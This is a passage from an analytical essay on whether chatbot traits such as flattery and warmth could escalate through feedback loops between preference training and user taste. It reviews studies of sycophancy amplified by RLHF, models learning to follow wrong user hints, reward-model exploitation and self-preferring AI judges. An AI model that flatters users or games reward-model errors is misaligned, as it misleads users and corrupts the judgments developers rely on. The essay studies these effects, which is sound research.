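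In all three models, preferences pass from one chooser to another in some way. *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations* (Nakahashi, 2017) considers what happens when they don't. Choosers in its main model can't see what other people prefer. They see only who is popular and who is not, and form an ideal from the traits of both groups. The population stays at the plainest, easiest trait as long as everyone's ideal lies between the average trait and the average among popular people.

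The trait becomes exaggerated if choosers dislike unpopular people so much that their ideal overshoots the average trait of popular people. In one of Nakahashi's examples, with three choosers for every person displaying the trait, an overshoot of about 35% of the gap between popular and unpopular people is enough. Of the four models, his best matches the situation of chatbot users, who see plenty of chatbot output but not one another's ratings.

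Boyd and Richerson's model would apply if other people imitated enthusiastic users. A newcomer might copy a colleague's idea of a good answer along with their choice of chatbot. User sorting would then have the inheritance it otherwise lacks, because as a trait grew, its admirers would give more ratings and attract more imitators. Whether people copy standards for chatbots in this way is an empirical question that none of these models addresses.

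### AI judges and their own style

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. A judge model reads two answers and picks the better one, and its choices can train the next model just as human choices can. Unlike a user and a chatbot, the judge and the model that writes the answers can have a common descent, since they may be the same model or two models built from the same base.

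Such judges often show self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as favouring one's own outputs over those of other models. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a raw measure of self-preference can mislead. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a trusted judgment of the same answer, and counts only the excess as bias. The style of the text and the data used in the judge's later training both affected the measured bias.

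*UDA* (2025) measured biases from −38% to +90% on one standard set of prompts, so some judges under-rated their own work. Large models tended to favour their own answers when the answers were anonymous and did so less when the real names appeared, while small models did the reverse.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) comes closest to testing for shared ancestry. It examined judges that handle both images and text, and every one favoured its own outputs, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. Four of the models were built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. When these four judged one another, the judge also favoured the other model's outputs in nine of the twelve pairings. This is what we would expect if related models inherit similar tastes along with similar styles. But four models from one family are a small sample, and the better-known judges in the study, Gemini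 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, are well behind current ones.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write in a certain style, and the training also makes the model favour that style when it judges. If its judgments are used to train a successor, which then becomes the next judge, the style and the preference for it pass on together. Selection on the style has then changed the preference too, as in Fisher's process, where B produces this effect in Lande's equations. The association forms differently, because mate choice brings separate genes together over generations, while here one round of training changes both how a model writes and how it judges.

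Researchers could measure this association much as Wilkinson and Reillo did in stalk-eyed flies. They would train several copies of a model to write with more or less of a trait, without training them to judge, and then test whether each copy's judgments had shifted in the same direction. *Beyond the Surface* found that later training affects self-preference, which makes such a shift plausible, but it did not isolate a single trait.

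Even a strong association might not produce a runaway. A judge that favours its own style may prefer the same amount of the trait as its own answers contain, and its verdicts would then keep the style stable. For the trait to escalate, the judge has to prefer answers with more of it than its own, and its successor has to prefer even more. Self-preference scores don't show whether this happens, because they measure whether a judge favours its own answers over those of others, not how much of the trait it prefers.

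The other limitation is that users have no part in this loop. The style could drift for several releases while human taste stayed the same, and users would mainly counter the drift by complaining or leaving. A developer could also weaken the association by using a judge from an unrelated family of models, or one that under-rates its own work.

### Which of these is Fisherian

Bailey and Moore describe exposure as part of the Fisher process, and the algebra supports this, since Ψ and B/G appear in the same sum. *Social runaway* (2019) goes further and applies the word "Fisherian" to social traits that have nothing to do with reproduction. Yet it also says that in the models that originate with Fisher, mating creates a genetic covariance, and exposure works without that covariance.

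If all users had identical tastes, exposure could still drive a loop, because everyone's taste would move together. Fisher's process would stop, because it works by increasing the share of choosers who have a stronger preference, and no one's preference would be stronger than anyone else's. Nakahashi's results also suggest that the distinction between the two processes affects outcomes. Having more choosers for each displayer makes exaggeration less likely in his all-genetic version, which he describes as a runaway driven by covariance, but more likely in his cultural version.

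AI judges therefore fit the term "Fisherian runaway" best, provided that their preferences escalate along with the style. User sorting also fits if people copy the enthusiasts' tastes, but without copying it only changes which users are counted. When chatbots change what their users like, the process is better called feedback through exposure. It may be just as powerful, but the evidence for it would be different. A survey that found no correlation between users' tastes and the chatbots they use would be evidence against sorting, but it would not be much evidence against exposure, which could have shifted everyone's tastes by the same amount.

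## From ratings to traits: how preference training moves a model

Tastes may follow a trait through exposure, user sorting or AI judges. The loop also needs judgments to move the trait, and researchers understand this half much better. The arithmetic can be done by hand. It shows that a trait can climb faster and faster over many releases while everyone's tastes stay the same, so an accelerating trait is not enough to establish a runaway.

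### The Price equation for training

The earlier formula, ΔT = Cov(ω, s), covers only the effect of selection. Soubki and colleagues derive the full Price equation, which has a second term because a training step may also change an answer's trait score, s, by some amount Δs. If E stands for an average over the answers the model gives before the step, the trait's average level changes by

ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]

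The probabilities must still add up to one, so the average of ω is 1. That makes E[ωs] − E[s] equal to the covariance of ω and s, which leaves

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The second term is called transmission. In biology, it covers systematic differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutations that shrink a bird's ornament in each generation.

Transmission is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the answer alone. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so flattery can become more common only if training makes flattering answers more likely. Transmission matters for properties inside the network. Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features of a two-billion-parameter model while training it on arithmetic word problems. One feature weakened early in training even though selection favoured it, because the network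 had begun to represent the same text differently.

### Traits that rise without a reward

The covariance can be positive even if the reward doesn't directly depend on the trait, as long as answers with more of the trait tend to get higher rewards for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. The preference in Lande's equations hitchhikes in the same sense.

To test the idea, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B". The model earned a reward only for choosing the correct option, whatever the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and control runs had no hints.

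After training, the researchers gave each model 512 new questions, showing each question twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They compared how often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested something else. A model that ignores hints scores 0 on this measure, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models whose training hints were right half the time or more came to follow almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, changing the hint made almost no difference. The Price equation accounted for the changes closely, with an average error below 0.033 in every condition.

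The likely reason is that copying raised the model's reward. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that copied hints that were right 50% of the time doubled its reward without doing any arithmetic. I hesitate to call this sycophancy, because relying on a fairly good hint is sensible for a model that struggles with sums. Still, deferring to the user became nearly universal even though no one had a taste for it and no person rated anything. Something similar could happen in ordinary preference training. Users are right about much of what they tell a chatbot, so training could increase agreement because answers that agree with the user are often accurate.

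The association can also work in the other direction. In a simulation with 8,192 possible answers, Soubki and colleagues made a trait rarer among good answers, and the same reward then reduced the trait.

They present the equation as a method of accounting, not forecasting, because ω is known only after the step. Predicting where a trait will go also requires knowing how training turns rewards into changes in probability.

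### How raters' bias becomes a model's trait

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) supplies that missing piece for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training. RLHF is meant to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If it did this perfectly, it would multiply the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, which is greater when the penalty is weaker.

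This means that ω is e^(βr)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The theorem is

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

For a trait that is either present or absent, this becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of answers that agreed before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), which is greatest when half the answers agree and close to zero when almost none do. It plays the part of G in Lande's equations, the variation that selection has to work with. A model that almost never endorses a false belief gives training little to amplify.

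Raters' bias enters through the reward model, where the gap between two answers' scores usually matches the log odds of raters choosing one over the other. If raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time, the log odds are ln(0.62/0.38), so the agreeing answer gets about 0.5 more reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit this log-odds relationship, agreeing answers get more reward on average exactly when the average log odds across such pairs favour agreement.

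A trait can win most comparisons and still have negative average log odds of winning. Suppose an agreeing answer has a 62% chance of beating a correcting one in nine pairs out of ten, but only a 0.5% chance in the tenth, where its error is blatant. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons overall, but its average log odds are −0.09 because the tenth pair's log odds are so strongly negative. Raters who mildly prefer agreement but firmly reject obvious falsehoods could therefore produce a reward model that favours correction on average.

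Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, thumbs-up data from customers, like the data OpenAI added in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, would favour agreement more than paid raters' judgments do, even before any chatbot changed anyone's taste.

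Their experiments measured how often existing reward models score answers that agree with the user above factual ones. The prompts were factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with three open reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for the smallest reward model (about 0.4 billion parameters) and the largest (7 billion).

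They then sampled several answers to each prompt from a model that had not yet had preference training, and kept the answer with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after preference training than before it.

This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap predicts the direction of the change, but weaker evidence about how widespread the gap is. The researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, so the reward gap may partly reflect an encouraging or confident style. On most prompts, the reward was higher for correction. Companies' own reward models are often much larger and could behave differently. Shapira and colleagues derive an agreement penalty that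 would cancel the amplification, but they leave testing it to later work.

### Climbing under a fixed taste

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to mistaken users agree with the mistake, and agreeing answers all earn 0.5 more reward than correcting ones. If the training strength β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The odds go from 30 to 70 to about 49 to 70, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 41%.

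If the developer builds the next release from the original model with the same reward, the result is 41% again. But if each release starts from the previous one, each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.65. The table also includes a model that starts with only 1% agreement.

| Release | Agreement, starting at 30% | Agreement, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
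| 2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 66% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 84% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

Everyone's taste stays the same throughout this table, and raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time at both the start and the end. The trait grows stronger because each release is trained on the same taste, starting from a model that earlier training has already moved in that direction.

The model that starts at 1% is easier to misread. One round of training barely affects it, so a developer who tested only the first release might see nothing to worry about. Each of the first ten releases adds more agreement than the one before, which looks like the "ever-increasing speed" of Fisher's process. But the acceleration comes entirely from p(1 − p), which grows until half the answers agree, so even an accelerating rise in a trait is not evidence of a runaway.

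The odds are more informative than the percentages because each release multiplies them by the same factor if taste is fixed, whereas the factor would grow if taste were strengthening. Developers also change their data and methods between releases, which would make this difference harder to detect. A more direct test would be to show people the same pairs of answers at different times and see whether their choices shift.

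Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, motivated by image generators, users pick their favourite from several candidates, and the next model trains on the picks. When there are many candidates, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r and rescales, as in the example. Ten rounds, each starting from the last model, are therefore equivalent to one round from the original model at ten times the strength.

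A penalty for departing from the starting model weakens when each round of training starts from the latest release. After ten releases, the penalty has restrained the model only a tenth as much as it would in a single round from the original. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average reward keeps rising towards the highest level the original model could reach, while the variation in reward disappears.

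Mixing in older data limits how far agreement rises. In the example that starts at 30%, suppose half of each round's training data comes from the original model and half from the selected answers. Agreement then rises to 36% after one round and eventually settles at about 42%.

A fixed taste can also make a trait rise and then fall. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, and correcting answers get 0, except for the one in a hundred that is so well put it gets 5. If the original model again agrees 30% of the time, the first release agrees 32% of the time and the next only 1.4%. The excellent corrections make up less than 1% of the original model's answers, 41% of the first release's and 98% of the next one's. Someone who saw only the rate of agreement might conclude that users had enjoyed agreement for a while and then tired of it.

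Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, found further patterns of this kind with a method that trains directly on people's choices, without a reward model. They kept people's preferences fixed and used each round's model in the next round, both to write answers for comparison and as the reference for the penalty. When updates were large and most answers were self-generated, the model could collapse onto very few answers if people ranked them consistently. If the preferences were circular, so that a majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the model could swing between answers indefinitely. Other settings guarantee that the process settles.

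Starting from the latest model is an existing practice. Chen and colleagues cite several training methods that replace the reference model as they go, and a widely used open-source library from the company Hugging Face supports doing so. However, these methods are for training within a project, so they aren't evidence of how a company builds one commercial release from another.

### When a model affects its own reward model

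The examples so far assume that both the taste and the reward stay fixed. In repeated preference training, developers collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers and use them to retrain the reward model. The latest model's behaviour therefore affects the reward used to train its successor.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse what can go wrong. They treat the reward model's score as the sum of an answer's true value to people and an error:

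r = U + error

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether the score comes from U or from the error. It therefore shifts the model towards answers that the reward model overrates, which are often unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The developer then collects judgments of these new answers and retrains the reward model. This may correct the original error, but by then the model is producing different answers, which the reward model may also overrate.

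Gauthier and colleagues call it alignment collapse when this cycle leads the model away from what people value. They say this happens because standard training doesn't account for how the model's current answers will change later reward models, and they propose a "foresighted" method that does. The cycle partly resembles chase-away selection, since the reward model becomes resistant to one exploit and the model then shifts to another.

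They studied when collapse happens in a simplified setting, where answers were points in a ten-dimensional space and people truly preferred one particular point. With a small reward model, standard training ended far from that point after 4,000 rounds. Using a larger reward model mostly solved the problem, as did keeping every past judgment for retraining. Keeping only the latest 500 judgments did not reliably help.

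Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a more encouraging result with language models. They used a large, fixed reward model to simulate human raters and trained much smaller reward models on its judgments. Over four rounds, the small models' scores came closer to the large model's, leaving fewer errors for the language model to exploit. The gains were slight after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

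The starting point for each round made a large difference. Restarting from the original model each time, with a reward model trained on all the judgments collected so far, was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, the departures from the original accumulated. Once such a model had learned to exploit the reward model severely, later rounds often failed to repair it. However, restarting from the original also discards any useful progress the latest model had made.

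The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. In both, fresh judgments kept the reward model accurate as long as it also retained the old ones. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, a reward model with enough capacity also helped. The experiments were small, though, and none used human raters. Wolf and colleagues' language model had 410 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot.

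Both groups also keep human taste fixed. Gauthier and colleagues hold U constant throughout, and Wolf and colleagues' simulated raters apply the same standards in every round. The reward model's scores can still change from one release to the next. A developer who saw flattery score higher than it did a year earlier might conclude that users now wanted more of it, when in fact the reward model had become less accurate.

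New human judgments would help to tell these cases apart, but would affect them differently. If the reward model is wrong about what people like, more judgments will tend to correct it and weaken the loop, which protects against alignment collapse. If people's tastes have moved towards the model's traits, more judgments will make the reward model reflect the new tastes more accurately. The next release will then follow those tastes more closely, which could speed up a Fisherian runaway.

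## From traits to tastes: how models change what users want

A change in taste can reach the next release through new human judgments only if exposure to chatbots has changed what people prefer and the judgments record that change. Since 2025, several research groups have followed people through days or weeks of chatbot use. Nearly all of them found that something changed, but in most cases it was not what preference training measures.

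### Four things that might change

After a month with a flattering chatbot, a person might differ from their earlier self in any of four ways.

| | What might change | Where a developer would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Flattering conversations become more or less enjoyable | Thumbs-up clicks, enjoyment ratings |
| Wanting | The person feels more or less drawn to have another one | Return visits, session length |
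| Standard | An answer has to be better, or needn't be as good, to seem acceptable | Thumbs-down clicks, complaints |
| Ranking | Offered a flattering answer and a plain one, the person picks the flattering one more or less often | Side-by-side comparisons |

How much a user enjoys a chatbot, how often they use it, how high their standards are, and which answers they prefer can change independently. For example, someone can tire of a chatbot and still keep opening it, or become harder to please without changing their mind about which of two answers is better.

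Fisherian runaway depends mainly on how choosers rank their options, because that is where a change of taste shows up. A hen that became more eager to mate, without changing which males she prefers, would give long-tailed males no extra advantage. Wanting can still matter indirectly. People who feel drawn back to a chatbot supply more of its ratings, which is one way users sort themselves, and a developer who rewards return visits trains on wanting directly.

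### Warmth over four weeks

Kirk and colleagues designed their four-week trial to measure liking and wanting separately. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated UK policy. A comparison group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

Everyone talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. To make them, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and similar behaviour. Adding this direction while the model wrote made it warmer, and subtracting it made it colder. The five versions used strengths from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5, and at 0 the model behaved as usual.

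After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, they found the warm versions about 7 points more engaging than the cold ones and 5 points more likeable, but no more helpful. Ratings were highest at a dose of +0.5 and lower at +1, so participants seem to like warmth only up to a point.

Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 other models, released from 2023 to 2025, on the same trait. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. This is clear evidence that the trait has grown, but we can infer little from it about taste. Since people liked a dose of 0.5 best, a developer could have kept gaining approval by making models warmer even if no user's taste had changed.

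Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Habituation, a fading response to something repeated, accounts for about half of this change, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from ratings of the cold versions, which rose by 0.19 points a session, apparently because participants got used to them.

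Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, and these ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. Sadness rose in all the groups over the month, slightly faster with the warm versions, though mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their chatbot. Participants also rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI, at the start and end of the month. After adjusting for their initial ratings, those with warm versions finished about 6 points above those with cold ones. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later.

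Participants varied a good deal around the averages. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of participants, while 23% wanted the chatbot more despite liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this second pattern.

The fall in liking could reflect either of two opposite changes in taste. People may have had enough warmth and now prefer less of it, which would damp the loop. Or they may have developed a tolerance, so that the same warmth pleased them less and they now prefer more, which would amplify the loop. Each participant interacted with only one version, so the ratings can't show which change occurred. The measures of wanting don't settle the question either. Intentions to seek AI companionship also peaked at around +0.5, so a stronger wish for AI company does not seem to be a wish for a warmer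 AI.

### Affirmation and its alternatives

Most experiments on sycophancy have used a single conversation, which is too short to show habituation. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs for three weeks, with 1,364 US adults. Participants in three of the groups each held 12 conversations with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. A fourth group used no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers chose topics on which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

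Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends or family. They generally favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted, whereas it should have grown from week to week if exposure had kept strengthening the preference. The trial cannot show how far each person moved from their starting point, because the opening survey asked about AI chatbots in general and the weekly surveys asked participants about their own chatbot.

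Participants did feel increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, the feeling declined over the month, and declined faster with warmer versions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for five days. Their ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness all rose, whether or not the chatbot used personal information about them.

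The trials differ in model, topic, length and question wording, and any of these differences could explain their conflicting results. Five days may be too short for users to get bored, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were debating policy. Habituation does not seem to be a general response to chatbots, so a developer could not rely on users getting tired of an agreeable one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contact than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent about as much time with others. The drop in satisfaction was associated with a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by other people and by the chatbot. They seem to have held their friends to a rising standard. People could come to favor a chatbot in this way without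 liking it more, because the alternatives had come to seem worse. But the alternatives in this finding are people, so it does not show whether users became more inclined to pick a sycophantic answer over a plain one.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 500 people a question much closer to that one. These people had short conversations with all three chatbots, without labels, and chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Preference training uses choices of this kind. But none of these people had taken part in the three-week trial, so their choices show how strong the taste is to begin with, not whether exposure strengthens it. Offering the same choice to people who had just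 finished the three weeks would have come close to answering the question.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, did ask about a preference both before and after exposure. Working with OpenAI, they analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

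The topics, which the researchers had assigned at random, made a large difference. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points among people told to discuss personal matters and by 9.5 points among those free to discuss anything, but fell slightly among those told to discuss impersonal topics. This is good evidence that a particular kind of exposure can change a preference. However, the preference is for AI over humans, not for a greater amount of some trait.

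Shi and colleagues also found that people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after allowing for their initial choice. But the researchers didn't set how much validation each person received, and someone who shared more problems would probably have received more of it. Twelve of the 13 behaviours they measured were associated with the shift towards choosing AI, so validation may just have been a sign of an emotional conversation.

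Their shorter experiments suggest a different explanation for much of the change. After five minutes of talking about an emotional experience, 70% of people assigned to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 46% of those assigned to a human stranger. People also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected. They may have been finding out what a chatbot could do, a discovery that would raise their preference only once, whereas a runaway needs a preference that rises again each time the trait does.

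### Rising standards

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied what happens to people's standards as chatbots improve. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and read answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can then vote for one answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. Because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, the researchers kept only votes on fixed versions, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

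For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. In 2024, when the site collected most of the votes, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that favoured one answer, with no trend over time. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In the early months of 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points, though this was based on few votes and a small set of models.

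Harder questions could have produced the same pattern, but the rise was still 1.63 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. The rise also appeared within individual voters, whom the site identified by network address. Newcomers who arrived later were harsher on their first recorded vote, presumably because they brought their standards from other chatbots. Voters were no harsher on a pair just after seeing a strong model, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

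Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters across the whole site rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so their standards had roughly kept pace with the models' quality.

If people got used to flattery as they apparently got used to quality, each release would have to flatter more to earn the same approval. This resembles Lande's relative preference, under which a female favours males who exceed the current average. But the Arena votes concern general quality, and flattery might work differently. The log also doesn't record which other chatbots each voter had used. Average model quality rose almost linearly over those 16 months, so anything else that changed steadily in that period could have contributed.

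### What a comparison leaves out

Chen and colleagues describe the votes with a threshold model. A voter rejects both answers if neither reaches the voter's standard, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose a voter would rate two answers 6 and 5 out of 10. The voter would pick the first answer with a standard of 4, but would choose "both are bad" with a standard of 7. Without that button, the voter would have picked the first answer both times, and the votes would not have shown the change in standard.

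Preference training usually works without the button. To see the effect on training, let the appeal of an answer be

a = q + ts

where s is the amount of a trait such as flattery, t is the user's taste for it, and q covers everything else about the answer. Let r be the user's standard. If both kinds of judgment follow the log-odds rule that reward models usually assume, then

log odds of a thumbs-up = a − r

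log odds of picking answer 1 over answer 2 = a₁ − a₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + t(s₁ − s₂)

The standard appears in the first equation but drops out of the second. A stronger taste raises t, which shifts comparisons towards the answer with more of the trait. Training on comparisons would therefore reflect the kind of change that a runaway requires, but not the drift that Chen and colleagues found.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a more general version in which an answer's score depends on the rater's state of mind. Effects that shift both answers' scores equally cancel out. They worry about effects that don't, and suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour answers that validate feelings. They have not yet tested this, and they attribute the strain to working conditions and distressing material, not to exposure to a chatbot's style.

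Thumbs-up clicks can mislead a developer in two ways when users' standards rise. Suppose that flattery adds 0.5 to an answer's appeal, and that users at first give a thumbs-up to 82% of plain answers and 88% of flattering ones. If their standard then rises by 1.5, the figures for the same answers drop to 50% and 62%. Flattery's lead also doubles from 6 points to 12, so users seem to care more about it. But in a direct comparison, they would have picked the flattering answer 62% of the time both before and after the rise.

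The opposite mistake is also possible. If the older release gave mostly plain answers and the newer one mostly flattering ones, a developer who pooled all the clicks would find 82% approval for plain answers and 62% for flattering ones. Training on that data would reduce flattery, even though users liked it as much as ever. Rising standards could therefore slow the loop by accident. Chen and colleagues recommend recording the date of each judgment and checking it against votes on unchanged models from the same period. This would remove the error, but rising standards would then no longer slow the loop in this way.

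### Have rankings changed?

The flat ranking on Chatbot Arena is weak evidence that users' taste for any one trait is stable. A growing taste for flattery would help whichever model in a pair flattered more, which would sometimes be the stronger model and sometimes the weaker one, so the effects on the ranking could cancel. Researchers can't measure flattery from the public log because it contains no text. But the log does record the length of each answer, so they could test whether the same voters, judging the same pairs, came to prefer longer answers.

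*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed individuals for longer, returning in 2025 to 530 people who had rated chatbot answers in 2023. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The researchers showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Of the themes the researchers identified in the descriptions, only the desire for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%.

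People may agree too readily with words they believe to be their own. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts and secretly swapped some of their preferences. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Someone who accepts a choice they never made would probably also accept a description of their tastes that they wrote two years ago, even if those tastes had since changed.

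People's choices in *PRISM-X* are more convincing evidence than their endorsements. The researchers trained two models on the 2023 ratings, and in 2025 the same people preferred both to the original model, partly because the trained models wrote longer answers. So tastes from 2023 still predicted choices two years later. The trained models were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and in 2025 each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100. These users therefore rewarded sycophancy in both years. To show that the taste had grown, a researcher would need to estimate its strength in 2023 in the same way. That would be difficult because the 2023 answers came from other models, which had instructions to stay under 50 words.

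Rankings can change in the short term. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated self-driving car behaving safely or unsafely, and the videos changed which driving clips they preferred afterwards. But the videos worked by changing beliefs about what the car could do, which is different from creating a lasting taste for a certain style of driving.

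None of these studies shows that exposure to a trait strengthens people's taste for it. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured how much of a trait people prefer, given them different amounts of it for some weeks, and then measured their preference again. Chen and colleagues propose a similar study of quality, in which people would use stronger or weaker AI and then judge the same saved pairs of answers. They would choose one answer from each pair and say whether each was acceptable. A later follow-up would check whether any effect lasted.

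The five versions that Kirk and colleagues built would make such a trial possible for warmth. Participants would choose among saved answers from all five versions, spend a month with one version, and then choose again. People given the warm versions should choose cooler answers than before if boredom explains the fall in liking, and warmer ones if tolerance explains it.

The size of the shift would matter as much as its direction. Suppose everyone's favourite dose of warmth starts at 0.5. After a month, people given the +1 version favour 0.6, and people given the −1 version favour 0.4. Taste would have shifted in the direction required for a runaway. But the favourites differ by 0.2 after exposures that differed by 2, so the favourite rises by a tenth of a unit for each unit of warmth. If taste peaks at a favourite dose, a runaway requires a rise of more than one unit for each unit of warmth.

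## When the closed loop runs away, settles or fades

Users' ratings change an AI's traits, and exposure to those traits may change users' tastes. Whether traits and tastes would run away together depends on how large each effect is compared with whatever undoes it. Two short equations illustrate this comparison, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The equations don't come from a published study, and nobody has fitted them to data.

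### Two equations

Let z be the average level of a trait, such as flattery, in one release of a chatbot, and let y be the strength of users' taste for it. From one release to the next,

Δz = a(y − cz)

Δy = ez − h(y − y₀)

The other symbols are constants:

- a is the training strength, meaning how far one round of training moves the trait.
- c is the counter-pressure, meaning how much taste it takes to hold up each unit of the trait.
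- e is the effect of exposure, meaning how much each unit of the trait adds to taste during one release.
- h is the rate at which users drift back to their original taste.
- y₀ is that original taste.

If exposure has no effect (e = 0), the trait rises until cz equals y₀ and settles at y₀/c. Without counter-pressure, it would keep climbing by the same amount in every release, as the log odds of agreement did in the earlier example where each release started from the last.

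Now suppose exposure does matter, and the trait stays at some level z for a long time. Taste stops changing when ez = h(y − y₀), which gives y = y₀ + (e/h)z. So e/h is the eventual rise in taste for each unit of the trait. The rise needed to hold up that unit is c. If e/h is smaller than c, taste can't keep up with the counter-pressure, and the trait settles at

z = y₀/(c − e/h)

If e/h is larger than c, each increase in the trait produces more than enough taste to sustain it, and both grow without limit. The condition for runaway is therefore

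e/h > c

This is the same comparison as in Lande's condition, with e/h in place of B/G and c in place of 1/w². But in Lande's basic model nothing pulls the preference back, so populations can rest anywhere along a line. Here users' drift back to y₀ leaves a single resting point. If users never drifted back (h = 0), any positive effect of exposure would produce a runaway.

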